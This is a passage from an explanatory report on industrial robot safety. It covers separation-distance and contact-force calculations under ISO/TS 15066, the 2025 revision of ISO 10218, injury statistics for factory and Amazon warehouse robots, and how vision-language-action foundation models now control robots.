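Of the four methods, the monitored stop differs least from a fenced cell. It saves time because someone can walk up to the arm and load a part without having to restart the robot afterward. But the arm still has power and will move again once the sensors detect no one in the space. A person crouching behind a fixture, where the sensors can't detect them, faces much the same danger as the workers who died when a colleague pressed the reset button. None of the four methods replaces lockout during repairs.

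Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact, while power and force limiting allows it. Each depends on a calculation.

### How far away a person has to be

With speed and separation monitoring, the arm has to stop before a person could reach it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula for the minimum distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks between the moment of detection and the moment the robot has stopped.
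- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at one metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person walks 0.64 metres. The robot travels 0.10 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while braking. The total is 0.89 metres before adding the margins C, Z_d and Z_r.

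Nearly three-quarters of this distance comes from the person walking, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its stopping distance. Sensor delay adds especially to the total because the person and the robot both keep moving during it. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 metres, so a robot that relies on a slow vision model needs noticeably more room.

The specification assumes a person moves at 1.6 metres per second when the system cannot measure their speed, and at two metres per second once they are within half a metre. Someone who runs or stumbles towards the arm may move faster.

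The method also slows production. If an aisle passes within a metre of the robot, everyone who walks by slows it down. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that the robot also has to slow down for other robots and driverless vehicles delivering parts. These unnecessary slowdowns give workers a reason to shrink the monitored zone, just as false stops from a dusty sensor give them a reason to disable a gate switch.

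Bricher and Müller tried to recover some of the lost time by combining the two methods. Their experimental system used a camera and learned models to locate a person's body parts. When someone came close, it slowed the arm to a speed at which contact would be acceptable, instead of stopping it. On a screwdriving task, this shortened the cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. Any plant that combines the methods this way needs to know what contact speed is acceptable.

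### From pain thresholds to force limits

ISO/TS 15066 limits both pressure and force, and the two sets of limits have different origins.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force to find the lowest pressure that caused pain, and a film on the probe recorded how the pressure was distributed. The researchers repeated the measurements in three rounds. DGUV, which commissioned the study, reports that pain thresholds differed greatly between people.

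A single limit therefore can't match everyone's threshold. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), which contains the table of limits that ISO adopted, explains that the limits are set at the third quartile of the participants' thresholds, so about three-quarters of the participants had already begun to feel pain at that pressure. The limits keep contact near the onset of pain, which should be well below the level that causes injury. People often call them pain thresholds, which may give the false impression that a robot within them never hurts anyone.

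DGUV's research institute drew the force limits from a review of 180 publications, looking for forces too small to cause even minor injury on a standard medical scale. The limit for sustained contact is 140 newtons for both the hand and the chest, about the weight of 14 kilograms. For a brief impact on either, the limit doubles to 280 newtons, because DGUV reads two earlier studies as supporting a factor of at least two.

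According to DGUV (2019), most of these limits were provisional when ISO published them, because no complete set of verified limits existed. Several groups have since run impact experiments on volunteers, but Zanella and colleagues note that the 2025 revision of the main robot standard kept the 2016 limits unchanged.

### From force to speed

In a collision that lasts a few hundredths of a second, the force may peak before the controller reacts, so an integrator can't rely on the controller to keep the force below a limit. The arm has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone. ISO/TS 15066 converts the force limit into a speed limit by modeling the collision as two masses connected by a spring.

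1. The robot, with effective mass m_R, hits a body part of effective mass m_H that is standing still.
2. The flesh compresses like a spring, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away. Compression is greatest at the moment when both are moving at the same speed.
3. By then, the two masses have together lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before the collision and μ is the combined mass of the pair, given by 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.
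4. The spring has stored that energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k.
5. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed, v = F/√(μk).

The table shows this calculation for a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms. It uses DGUV's stiffness values for measuring equipment and the body masses from ISO/TS 15066.

| Term | Meaning | Hand | Chest |
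| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Force limit for a brief impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| k | Stiffness of the body part | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| m_H | Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| m_R | Effective mass of the robot | 15 kg | 15 kg |
| μ | Combined mass | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| v | Highest speed before contact | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

The robot is not allowed to hit the chest faster than the hand, even though the chest is softer. A hand weighs little and moves out of the way, while a 40-kilogram torso stays where it is and absorbs more of the robot's energy.

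The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a five-kilogram load therefore has an estimated effective mass of 15 kilograms. Doubling that estimate to 30 kilograms lowers the permitted speed by only about 1% for a free hand, but from 0.54 to 0.43 metres per second for the chest.

Zanella and colleagues criticise the estimate because an arm's effective mass depends on its pose and on the direction of the blow. They cite experiments in which the estimate was often too high, so robots worked more slowly than necessary. But in some poses it was too low, which allowed robots to move too fast.

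The formula also treats the robot as a coasting mass. If the motors keep pushing during the collision, they add to the force until the controller intervenes.

### Sharp tools

Everything so far assumes contact with a reasonably blunt surface. When the contact area is small, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. For the back of the hand, the lower of DGUV's two pressure limits is 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 in a brief impact. If a tool's edge hits the hand over a tenth of a square centimetre and the pressure is even, the permitted force is only 38 newtons, and the permitted speed falls from 1.35 to 0.18 metres per second. For a point a tenth of that size, it falls to about two centimetres per second, which is too slow for production.

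Even a light robot arm can be a serious hazard when it carries a sharp tool. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which researchers at the German Aerospace Center fitted a light arm with tools including a screwdriver and a knife, and drove them into animal tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into the soft tissue.

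Padding and rounded corners help by spreading the force. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area from one square centimetre to two allows the robot to move twice as fast. This seems too generous under DGUV's rules, which require the robot to meet both a pressure limit and a force limit. On the back of the hand, the force limit is stricter once the contact area exceeds about three-quarters of a square centimetre, and it protects deeper tissue that padding doesn't shield.

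### Clamping

A hand resting on a table can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification lowers the force limit for sustained contact but doesn't change the collision model for a trapped body part. They recommend treating the trapped part as if it had infinite mass, so that μ equals the robot's own effective mass. For the 15-kilogram robot, the highest speed against a hand then drops from 1.35 to 0.26 metres per second, even if the first peak in force is allowed to reach 280 newtons. The lower speed is almost the same as the usual limit for teaching a robot by hand. After the peak, the arm must push with no more than 140 newtons.

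DGUV says that clamping of the hands and lower arms usually determines how an integrator has to set up the whole system. A robot arm that places parts on a table can trap fingers in every cycle, so the speed limit for contact with a hand that is free to move rarely determines how fast the arm can run. If an integrator can't rule out clamping entirely, DGUV accepts it only for the upper limbs.

The guidance also requires that a trapped person have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. In the deaths of 1981 and 1984, co-workers were beside the robot but could not get it off the victim. A force limit makes being trapped much less dangerous, but someone working alone still needs to reach the switch with a free hand.

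### The face and eyes

The limits for the head are much lower. DGUV's table allows 65 newtons of sustained force on the face and does not allow more for a brief impact. For a head of 4.4 kilograms, the formula gives a speed of about 0.13 metres per second. Contact with the eyes or larynx is not acceptable at any speed.

In practice, designers have to keep the robot away from people's heads. They can limit the arm's range with a safety function, mount the work low on a table, or put up a transparent screen. But people move their heads, and DGUV's list of situations to plan for includes someone leaning over to watch the process, dealing with a malfunction, or picking up a fallen part. Fenced robots killed people during much the same activities. An arm that never rises above a standing worker's waist can still hit that worker in the face when they bend down to look at a jam.

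### A changed task

To check a workstation, an integrator places a spring-mounted force sensor at the points where contact is likely and lets the robot run into it. If the robot's path is well planned, DGUV accepts measurements of a few selected contacts. It also wants companies to inspect the system every year and repeat measurements after a change of program or parts, since the old figures may no longer apply.

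Suppose a company uses an arm to pack foam blocks and later switches it to metal brackets. The arm looks no more dangerous and its speed and force settings stay the same, but the brackets have corners and add to its effective mass. If nobody repeats the measurements, the plant is relying on results from the foam blocks, which pose a different hazard.

This problem is much bigger with a robot controlled by a foundation model. A user can ask it to pick up an object that nobody considered during the measurements, and it may carry the object along a new path each time. The separate safety system can still enforce the speed and force limits whatever the model does, which is a major advantage of this method. But several other precautions in DGUV's guidance depend on the program, such as turning edges away from the operator during a movement and keeping large movements away from sensitive parts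 of the body. A model that plans its own movements may not take these precautions.

DGUV lets integrators count a limit on speed or force during the measurements only if the limit is a safety function. By the same reasoning, telling a foundation model to move gently near people would not count. An integrator could instead set the limits for the most dangerous object the robot might pick up, but this would make the robot slower. People would then again have an incentive to weaken the protection, and anyone with access to the safety settings could do so by raising a limit, which is harder for others to notice than a missing fence.

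### Why the standard stopped speaking of collaborative robots

All these gaps concern what the robot is doing, and the same bare arm may be safe in one task and dangerous in another. DGUV had already warned in 2017 that the label "lightweight" is no indication of a robot's safety. Zanella and colleagues describe the risk that people assume a cobot is safe by design and therefore install too few other protections.

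The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, therefore dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, the standard no longer distinguishes such robots from other industrial robots and instead refers to collaborative applications, meaning those with one or more collaborative tasks. ISO (2025) treats the robot on its own as an incomplete machine and covers hazards from processes such as welding or cutting in the second part of the standard, which deals with the finished application.

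Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066 and works for Universal Robots, explains in Machine Design that an application comprises the tool, the workpieces, the intended use and the task program. By this definition, replacing a fixed program with a foundation model changes the application even if the hardware stays the same. It would be hard to argue that the old risk assessment still covers it.

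Sellers still use the old term "collaborative". *Epson Expands Industrial Robot Safety Portfolio with First Collaborative Robot* (Occupational Health & Safety, September 2026) reported on a new force-limited arm that may be able to work without barriers after a proper risk assessment. Catalogue readers could easily overlook the need for that assessment.

### What else changed in 2025

The revision brought the content of ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard, so the contact limits now appear in an annex to Part 2. Nelson Shea expects the specification to eventually become a separate standard again.

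It also spells out more than 20 safety functions for the robot itself, where the 2011 edition required only a few. She says many of the changes make explicit what careful readers had already inferred, but that every manufacturer still has gaps to close before ISO withdraws the old edition, probably in spring 2027.

Another change divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions explains that Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Their safety functions usually need only performance level b. Class II covers nearly all other industrial robots and keeps the stricter requirements. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. That test suits a bare arm, but the tool needs its own assessment because even a weak arm can cut someone if it is holding a blade.

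New requirements also cover cybersecurity. These matter more once software limits have replaced a fence, because an intruder could change the force or speed settings over a network and remove the protection without entering the building.

The United States adopted the revision as R15.06-2025. Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the first part of the international text grew from 50 to 95 pages and the second from 72 to 223. Many companies buy an arm and a gripper and assemble them themselves, and Nelson Shea notes that they may not realise the second part applies to them. A small workshop that bought a light arm because it was easy to set up now has 223 pages to read, and many such workshops will probably not read them.

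### What injury records show about collaborative robots

Light arms have been in use for more than fifteen years, but the main American sources don't show how often these arms injure people, because they don't separate them from other robots.

The Ohio compensation claims can't fill the gap, because their "collaborative" label refers to the type of task, not the type of robot. Suresh and colleagues coded only 34 of the 1,076 claims as involving autonomous or automatic robots. That number would be surprisingly low if the categories separated conventional robots from the newer arms.

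*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* classifies robots only as stationary or mobile, so a light arm on a workbench is in the same group as a welding robot behind a fence.

Few injuries have been attributed to these arms, perhaps because the arms are safe, because too few people have worked near them for long enough, or because the records fail to identify them.

There is good physical reason to think they rarely kill. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms moving at 0.54 metres per second carries about two joules of energy, while a large conventional arm with an effective mass of 300 kilograms moving at two metres per second would carry 600. Lower energy should make fatal crushing much less likely, but it doesn't rule out a fatal injury from a sharp tool or a fall, and it would offer little protection if a two-legged robot toppled onto someone.

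The absence of known deaths would add little to this argument. Suppose 20,000 light arms had each worked for five years, giving 100,000 robot-years. If their death rate matched the rough estimate given earlier for stationary robots in the United States, we would expect about one death, but there would be a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none. To be reasonably confident that their rate was lower, we would need about 300,000 robot-years without a death, and someone would have to search the records properly for deaths.

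Non-fatal injuries are harder to judge. People spend far more time within reach of a light arm than of a fenced robot, so light arms could cause more injuries per robot even if the risk per hour is lower. Many of these injuries would be pinched fingers and small cuts, too minor for OSHA's severe injury reports, and contact within the limits should cause no injury to report.

Missing codes are therefore the most certain explanation for the lack of reports, because they would hide these injuries even if they were common. Low exposure may well have contributed, especially in the early years. The arms are probably less deadly than conventional robots, but these records don't show that they cause fewer injuries.

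Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number in injury reports, which would be an easy way to identify the arm. Investigators would also need to note the tool, the workpiece, the speed and force settings, and whether anyone had changed the task since the last measurements, because the same model can be almost harmless in one workshop and dangerous in another.

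## Warehouse robots and the effect of robots on total injuries, 2012 to 2026

Driverless vehicles also work without a fence. On 9 December 2015, an alarm sounded on a driverless forklift at a water bottling plant in Washington State. The forklift steered by lasers and by reflectors around the warehouse. When its sensors detected something in its path, it stopped and sounded the alarm until someone removed the obstacle. The obstacle was often a long strip of plastic wrap that had torn off a pallet and caught on the forks.

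State investigators, working from preliminary data, believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out such a strip (eLCOSH, *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, 2018). The sensors probably did not cover the space where he was. Once the plastic was gone, they detected no obstacle, so the forklift resumed its task and lowered its forks, crushing him against the wheel cover. A co-worker who had heard noises over the radio saw him slumped over the vehicle. When it started moving again, the co-worker hurried over and triggered an emergency stop.

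The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and someone would then have had to reset the forklift by hand before it could restart. Without the emergency stop, the forklift resumed work as soon as its path was clear, much like the Japanese robot that killed a worker in 1978 after he tripped a limit switch.

An automatic restart makes sense when a pedestrian crosses in front of a forklift and walks on, but it is dangerous when a person has to reach under the machine to clear the obstacle. This forklift restarted the same way in both cases. Someone had to walk over to remove the plastic anyway, so requiring a reset after that kind of stop would have added only a few seconds.

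The investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into their written procedures, train workers in them, and use refresher courses and spot checks to make sure people comply. These measures are sensible, but they all depend on a worker remembering to use the emergency stop when responding to an alarm that goes off all the time. State rules already barred employers from letting anyone under raised forks, and the forklift had warning signs about it. The plant also bought long-handled snipping tools, according to Claims Journal. These probably help more than another sign would, because a worker can cut the plastic without going under the forks.

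### Interventions without a gate

A driverless forklift in an open warehouse has no interlocked gate around it, so its own sensors have to detect people, and those sensors may not cover the places where people go to fix it. Suresh and colleagues describe one of the Ohio compensation claims, in which a worker reached under a guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand.

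Remote-controlled machines can injure people in a similar way. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes an operator who was moving a demolition robot's power cable while wearing its remote control at the waist. The operator had not put the robot into emergency stop, and when the control bumped against the robot, it moved and pinned the operator against a wall.

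Some warehouses keep the fence and put a whole fleet of robots behind it. At an Amazon warehouse that Fortune (2019) described, a worker went onto the robots' floor to pick up fallen items and clear jams, wearing a belt that made nearby robots halt. The belt reduces the incentive to skip the safe procedure, because workers don't have to stop the entire floor to pick up one item. But it protects only someone who is wearing it, and only if the robots receive its signal.

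### The case that robots prevent injuries

These accidents do not show that robots make work more dangerous overall, because accident reports leave out the injuries that robots prevent. A robot that lifts castings all day, for example, may spare several people a back injury. Economists have tried to estimate such benefits by comparing injury rates in places with more and fewer robots.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, used injury rates that American workplaces reported to OSHA from 2005 to 2011. OSHA collected these from about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in high-hazard industries. Nobody had recorded which of them had robots, so the researchers estimated how exposed each local labour market was:

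Exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry in 1990) × (robots in that industry nationally per 1,000 of its workers in 1990)

For example, if a tenth of an area's workers made cars in 1990 and the car industry now has 50 robots per 1,000 workers, car making adds five robots per 1,000 workers to the area's exposure.

Companies may buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries, such as a boom in orders. The researchers therefore predicted exposure in the United States from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries, and used only this predicted exposure to estimate the effect on injuries. The table gives the effect of 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation.

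| Injuries counted | Average per 100 full-time workers a year | Estimated change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Those leading to time off, restricted work or a transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Those leading to time off | 2.15 | +0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

In manufacturing alone, the total fell by 1.75 from an average of 6.35, or 28%. The researchers found no significant effect in services, where there are few industrial robots, as one would expect if robots caused the decline. Between 1996 and 2001, injuries did not fall faster in the areas that later gained the most robots. The result also held after the researchers excluded the electronics industry and accounted for competition from Chinese imports.

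The size of the effect is less convincing than its direction. To estimate the savings, Gihleb and colleagues apply their main result to everyone who worked in the United States in 2011. This implies that one extra robot prevents almost nine injuries a year, which is hard to believe. Applying the manufacturing result only to manufacturing, which had roughly a tenth of American jobs, lowers the estimate to about 1.3 injuries prevented per robot each year. That is still high, but not absurd for a machine that replaces heavy lifting on two or three shifts.

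Another reason for caution is that OSHA's sample changed from year to year under rules it did not fully disclose. The injury rates are also per worker, so they do not fall simply because a plant employs fewer people, but they can fall if it eliminates its most dangerous jobs. The workers who lost those jobs may have found safer work, more dangerous work or none. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by about 10% with the same increase in exposure, and people reported more days of poor mental health. Ang and Kim (2025) found that American hospital admissions fell overall in areas with more automation but rose among the middle-aged, particularly for conditions linked to despair.

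The German part of the study followed 6,228 people between 1994 and 2016 and mainly measured disability rather than injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots was associated with a 5% lower risk of disability and a 4% lower chance of doing physically demanding work. Mental health did not get worse. The survey asked about work accidents only until 1999. For those years, the estimated fall in the chance of an accident was 1.8 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

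### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, and its fleet of mobile robots has since grown from thousands to more than 750,000, by Amazon's count. In a warehouse without them, a worker may walk 10 to 20 miles a day between shelves, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. In a robotic warehouse, robots bring the shelves to a worker who stands in one place and picks out the goods.

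*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) examines the effect of robots on injuries using yearly records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries, meaning those that cause someone to miss work, and a 77% increase in other injuries.

Whether total injuries rose or fell depends on how common each kind was to begin with, so it can't be worked out from these percentages alone. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 100 injuries a year, half of them severe. With robots, the 50 severe injuries would become 30 and the other 50 would become about 89, raising the total to 119. The total would fall only if more than about two-thirds of the original injuries were severe.

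A faster pace of work appears to explain at least part of the increase. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as at other sites. If a robot halves the strain of each pick and the worker makes two and a half times as many, the total strain rises by a quarter. The work also falls mostly on the same few muscles. Minor injuries rose most sharply during the rushes around Prime Day and the winter holidays, which fits this explanation because the robots were there all year.

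After investigating Amazon, the Senate HELP Committee concluded that the company had studied the link between speed and injuries for years and had refused safety improvements that might reduce productivity. So production pressure, which tempts factory workers to skip lockout, can also injure warehouse workers who follow every rule.

Other comparisons of Amazon's sites seem to contradict this study and each other, partly because they count different injuries.

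| Source | Years | Injuries counted | Robotic sites compared with others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–20 | Missed work | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–20 | No missed work | 77% higher |
| Reveal, a news organisation, in Engadget | 2016–19 | Missed work or restricted duties | 50% higher |
| SOC, a coalition of unions, in OnLabor | 2019 | "Serious" injuries | 54% higher |
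| Amazon, in Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023) | 2022 | All recordable injuries | 15% lower |
| Amazon, in Retail Brew | 2022 | Missed work | 18% lower |

Reveal's "serious" injuries include those that put a worker on restricted duties, according to the excerpt of its investigation in the AI Incident Database. Burtch and colleagues count these as non-severe, so Reveal's increase is compatible with their decrease in severe injuries. Amazon's figure for missed work is also consistent with that decrease. Amazon's lower total is harder to reconcile with the 77% increase in non-severe injuries, although the company may have changed the work by 2022. A simple comparison between sites also does not account for differences in their age, size or products.

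The academic study is the most careful of these, but it has weaknesses too. Amazon chose which warehouses to automate. Burtch and colleagues use methods that include a triple difference, which adds a further comparison to the usual comparison of changes at sites with and without robots. This removes the effect of lasting differences between sites, but not of every change that happened to arrive with the robots. The line between severe and minor injuries also depends on what a manager does. A sprained wrist counts as severe if the worker goes home, but not if a manager finds the worker a desk job. A robotic site that offered more light duty would therefore appear to have fewer severe injuries and more minor ones, even if the injuries themselves were the same.

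### Why factories and warehouses differ

In the American factory data, injuries that led to restricted work or a job transfer, but no time off, fell by almost one per 100 workers, or nearly half the average. Injuries with time off did not measurably change. Amazon's warehouses show nearly the opposite pattern, with fewer injuries that caused missed work and more that did not.

Part of the difference may reflect how employers report time off rather than actual injuries, a concern Gihleb and colleagues cite. But the robots also do different work. A welding or lifting robot usually takes over the whole task, so workers no longer strain their shoulders doing it. A warehouse robot saves workers the walking, but they still have to pick the items, at whatever rate the robots can deliver shelves.

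The strain can come from the workstation as well as the pace. Amazon attributed 55% of its recordable injuries in 2022 to musculoskeletal disorders such as sprains and back problems. It has introduced a newer system that presents goods at a height where workers no longer regularly have to squat or reach above their heads. This should reduce the strain, unless the company raises the target again because the movements are easier.

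A foundation model that let a robot pick varied goods could remove much of this strain, because the robot would do the whole task. If the robot could pick only the easy items, workers would be left with the awkward and heavy ones, and their injuries could rise even though they picked fewer items overall.

### China, Korea and Europe

China has added robots faster than any other large economy. Its total rose from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019. Over the same years, its serious workplace accidents fell by 82% and its rate of workplace deaths by 51%. Luo, Tang and colleagues compared cities whose industries adopted many robots with cities whose industries adopted few. Their summary, *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (VoxDev, 2025), attributes about 70% of both declines to robots.

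VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* reports that one more robot per 1,000 workers goes with 0.035 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 inhabitants. In a city of a million people, half of them working, this would mean that 500 robots prevent 35 deaths a year, or one for every 14 robots. That is probably far too high, because few factory jobs are dangerous enough. Cities that gained robots may also have gained newer factories and stricter inspectors, and the researchers' checks may not have fully separated the effects of these changes from those of the robots.

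Their results from a household survey are easier to believe because they do not depend on what city officials chose to report. Between 2009 and 2015, a one standard deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced a person's chance of a work injury by 2.25 percentage points, and older and less educated workers benefited most. Most of the improvement came from existing jobs becoming safer, not from people losing their jobs.

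South Korea had 932 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020, against a world average of 126. A Bank of Korea study linked robots to an 8% fall in workplace injuries and a 16.9% fall in those causing permanent disability, according to The Korea Times (2023). Yet the country's rate of work deaths, 4.57 per 100,000 workers, was about two and a half times Spain's. The two findings are compatible because the national death rate also covers construction, fishing and factories without robots.

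De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, examined manufacturing in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019. They estimated that 10% more robots meant 1.96% fewer injuries but only 0.066% fewer deaths. A later summary by the same researchers, IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, links the growth in robots to falls of 3.2% in injury rates and 4.3% in death rates. The two sets of figures are for different increases in robots, so their sizes need not match. But the effect on deaths was about a thirtieth of the effect on injuries in the paper and larger than the effect on injuries in the summary, which suggests that the estimate for deaths is fragile.

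Both versions find the benefit only in high-tech industries such as electronics and machinery. In low-tech manufacturing, where most of the injuries happen, robots made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect that companies competing on cost use robots to speed up work and spend less on training. They also find that the benefit depends on how much influence workers have. Their article *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (Social Europe, 2025) reports the clearest improvements in Finland, Denmark and Belgium and none in countries with weak unions, such as Hungary and Greece. Underreporting could distort this comparison, because where workers fear for their jobs, robots may prevent injuries that would never have been reported.

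*Robot Adoption and Occupational Health* (Filomena and Principe, 2025) found that robots reduced both fatal and non-fatal accidents in Italy between 2008 and 2018, especially among men. Factory robots probably reduce injuries on balance, since studies in several countries have found effects in the same direction. The size of their effect on deaths is much less certain.

### Total injuries and injuries caused by robots

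Total injuries include all injuries at work, and robots cause only a tiny share of them. American employers reported more than 5,000 work deaths in 2019, while Layne's count of robot-related deaths averages 1.6 a year. If robot-related deaths had doubled, total deaths would have risen by about 0.03%, which no economic study could detect.

Accident investigations have the opposite limitation, because they cannot measure how many injuries robots prevent. Suppose 1,000 plants each use a robot to replace a lifting job that injures someone's back every two years, preventing 500 injuries a year. At the rough American rate of one death per 100,000 robot-years, these robots would kill one person in a century. Even if they were ten times as dangerous, they would kill one person a decade, and an economist would still find a large improvement in safety. An investigator would see only the fatal accidents,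 such as a worker being crushed while clearing a jam.

Robots may well prevent more harm than they cause, but that does not excuse the death, because the plant still gets the benefit of robotic lifting if workers lock the robot out before they go in. The people who benefit may also not be the ones put at risk. Workers who used to do the lifting avoid back injuries, while maintenance technicians take on a new risk of being crushed.

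A fall in total work deaths can hide a rise in one sector, as it did in South Korea in the first quarter of 2026. Total deaths fell to 113, the lowest first-quarter figure on record, while deaths in manufacturing rose from 29 to 52, according to *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%* (Kim, 2026). These figures cover all machinery, not just robots. The labour ministry responded to a rise in crushing accidents by telling plants to cut the power during maintenance and repair.

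The economic studies give some reason to expect that robots controlled by foundation models will also prevent injuries, because they could take over heavy tasks that fixed programs cannot handle. But most of the factory robots in those studies worked behind fences, so they removed people from the danger as well as the task. If a model-controlled robot carries boxes through a crowded aisle, people no longer have to lift the boxes, but they are still close to the robot.

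## Foundation models take control of robots, 2022 to 2026

In July 2026, Google DeepMind showed Apptronik's two-legged robot Apollo 2 responding to a request to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, turned the camera images and the request into movements of the whole body.

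### From a sentence to a movement

Most such models have the same three parts, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026): a visual encoder that processes the images, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that outputs the movements. A request about a watering can would pass through them roughly like this.

1. The robot's cameras take pictures of the room. Many robots also report the positions of their joints.
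2. The visual encoder divides each picture into patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers. Earlier training on captioned web images has brought the numbers for a picture of a watering can close to those for the words.
3. The language model processes these numbers together with the instruction.
4. The action decoder outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of movements, such as the next 25 small shifts of the hand.
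5. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the can is in the bin.

The model is a probability distribution π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of each movement a, given the observations o so far and the instruction l. To train it, people steer robots through tasks by remote control, and engineers adjust the model until it assigns a high probability to the movements those people made. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot.

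This basic method does not account for injuries. A model trained this way keeps the robot's arm away from people's hands only if the demonstrators did so in similar scenes, and someone who records demonstrations alone in a laboratory rarely has to avoid anyone. Developers can add safety examples afterwards, but only for situations they have thought of.

The type of decoder affects how predictable the robot is. Some models divide each movement into steps and output them one at a time, like words. Several newer models use a faster method, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth movement. Given the same picture and request, these newer models can produce a different movement on the second attempt, unless an engineer fixes the random numbers.

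In 2022, a system called SayCan used a language model only as a planner, to choose what the robot should do next. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was a single model that researchers trained on web data and robot demonstrations together. It output the robot's movements directly, and it made this approach well known.

### The leading systems of late 2026

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. An embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks with people, plans the steps and tracks progress through tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The vision-language-action model carries out each step. On 10 November the company announced a new version of this model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as its most capable so far.

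EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports on a trial with Mercedes-Benz in which an Apollo 2 robot gathered parts into kits. The reasoning model followed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the hands and arms. Google reported that 96% of the pick-and-pack operations succeeded.

Google has many competitors. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, develops the π series of action models. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists about ten families of embodied reasoning models, including ones from NVIDIA and Tencent. General models can also control robots without a special version of the model for robotics. *Inspect Robots* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three other language models stack bowls, sort objects, put things in a safe and cap a pen.

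Much of this work, including the humanoid trials, still takes place in laboratories and pilot projects. Any developer can use ER 2 through Google's website, but Google offers its action models only to early-access partners.

### What a fixed program let engineers assume

Robot safety practice grew up around fixed programs, and it relies on several assumptions that such programs made true.

One assumption is that the program stays the same. This is still true in a narrow sense, because a model's parameters do not change between updates. But the parameters are billions of numbers rather than a list of movements, so the robot's behavior has to be checked by testing instead of by reading the program, and a test covers only the scenes that someone set up.

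Engineers also assume that they know the arm's path, which they use to decide where to reinforce the fence and where to measure contact forces. With a learned model, they can instead make the weaker assumption that the arm stays inside a box whose limits the safety system enforces. This is enough if people stay out of the box, but if people share it with the arm, engineers have to assume that a collision could happen anywhere inside.

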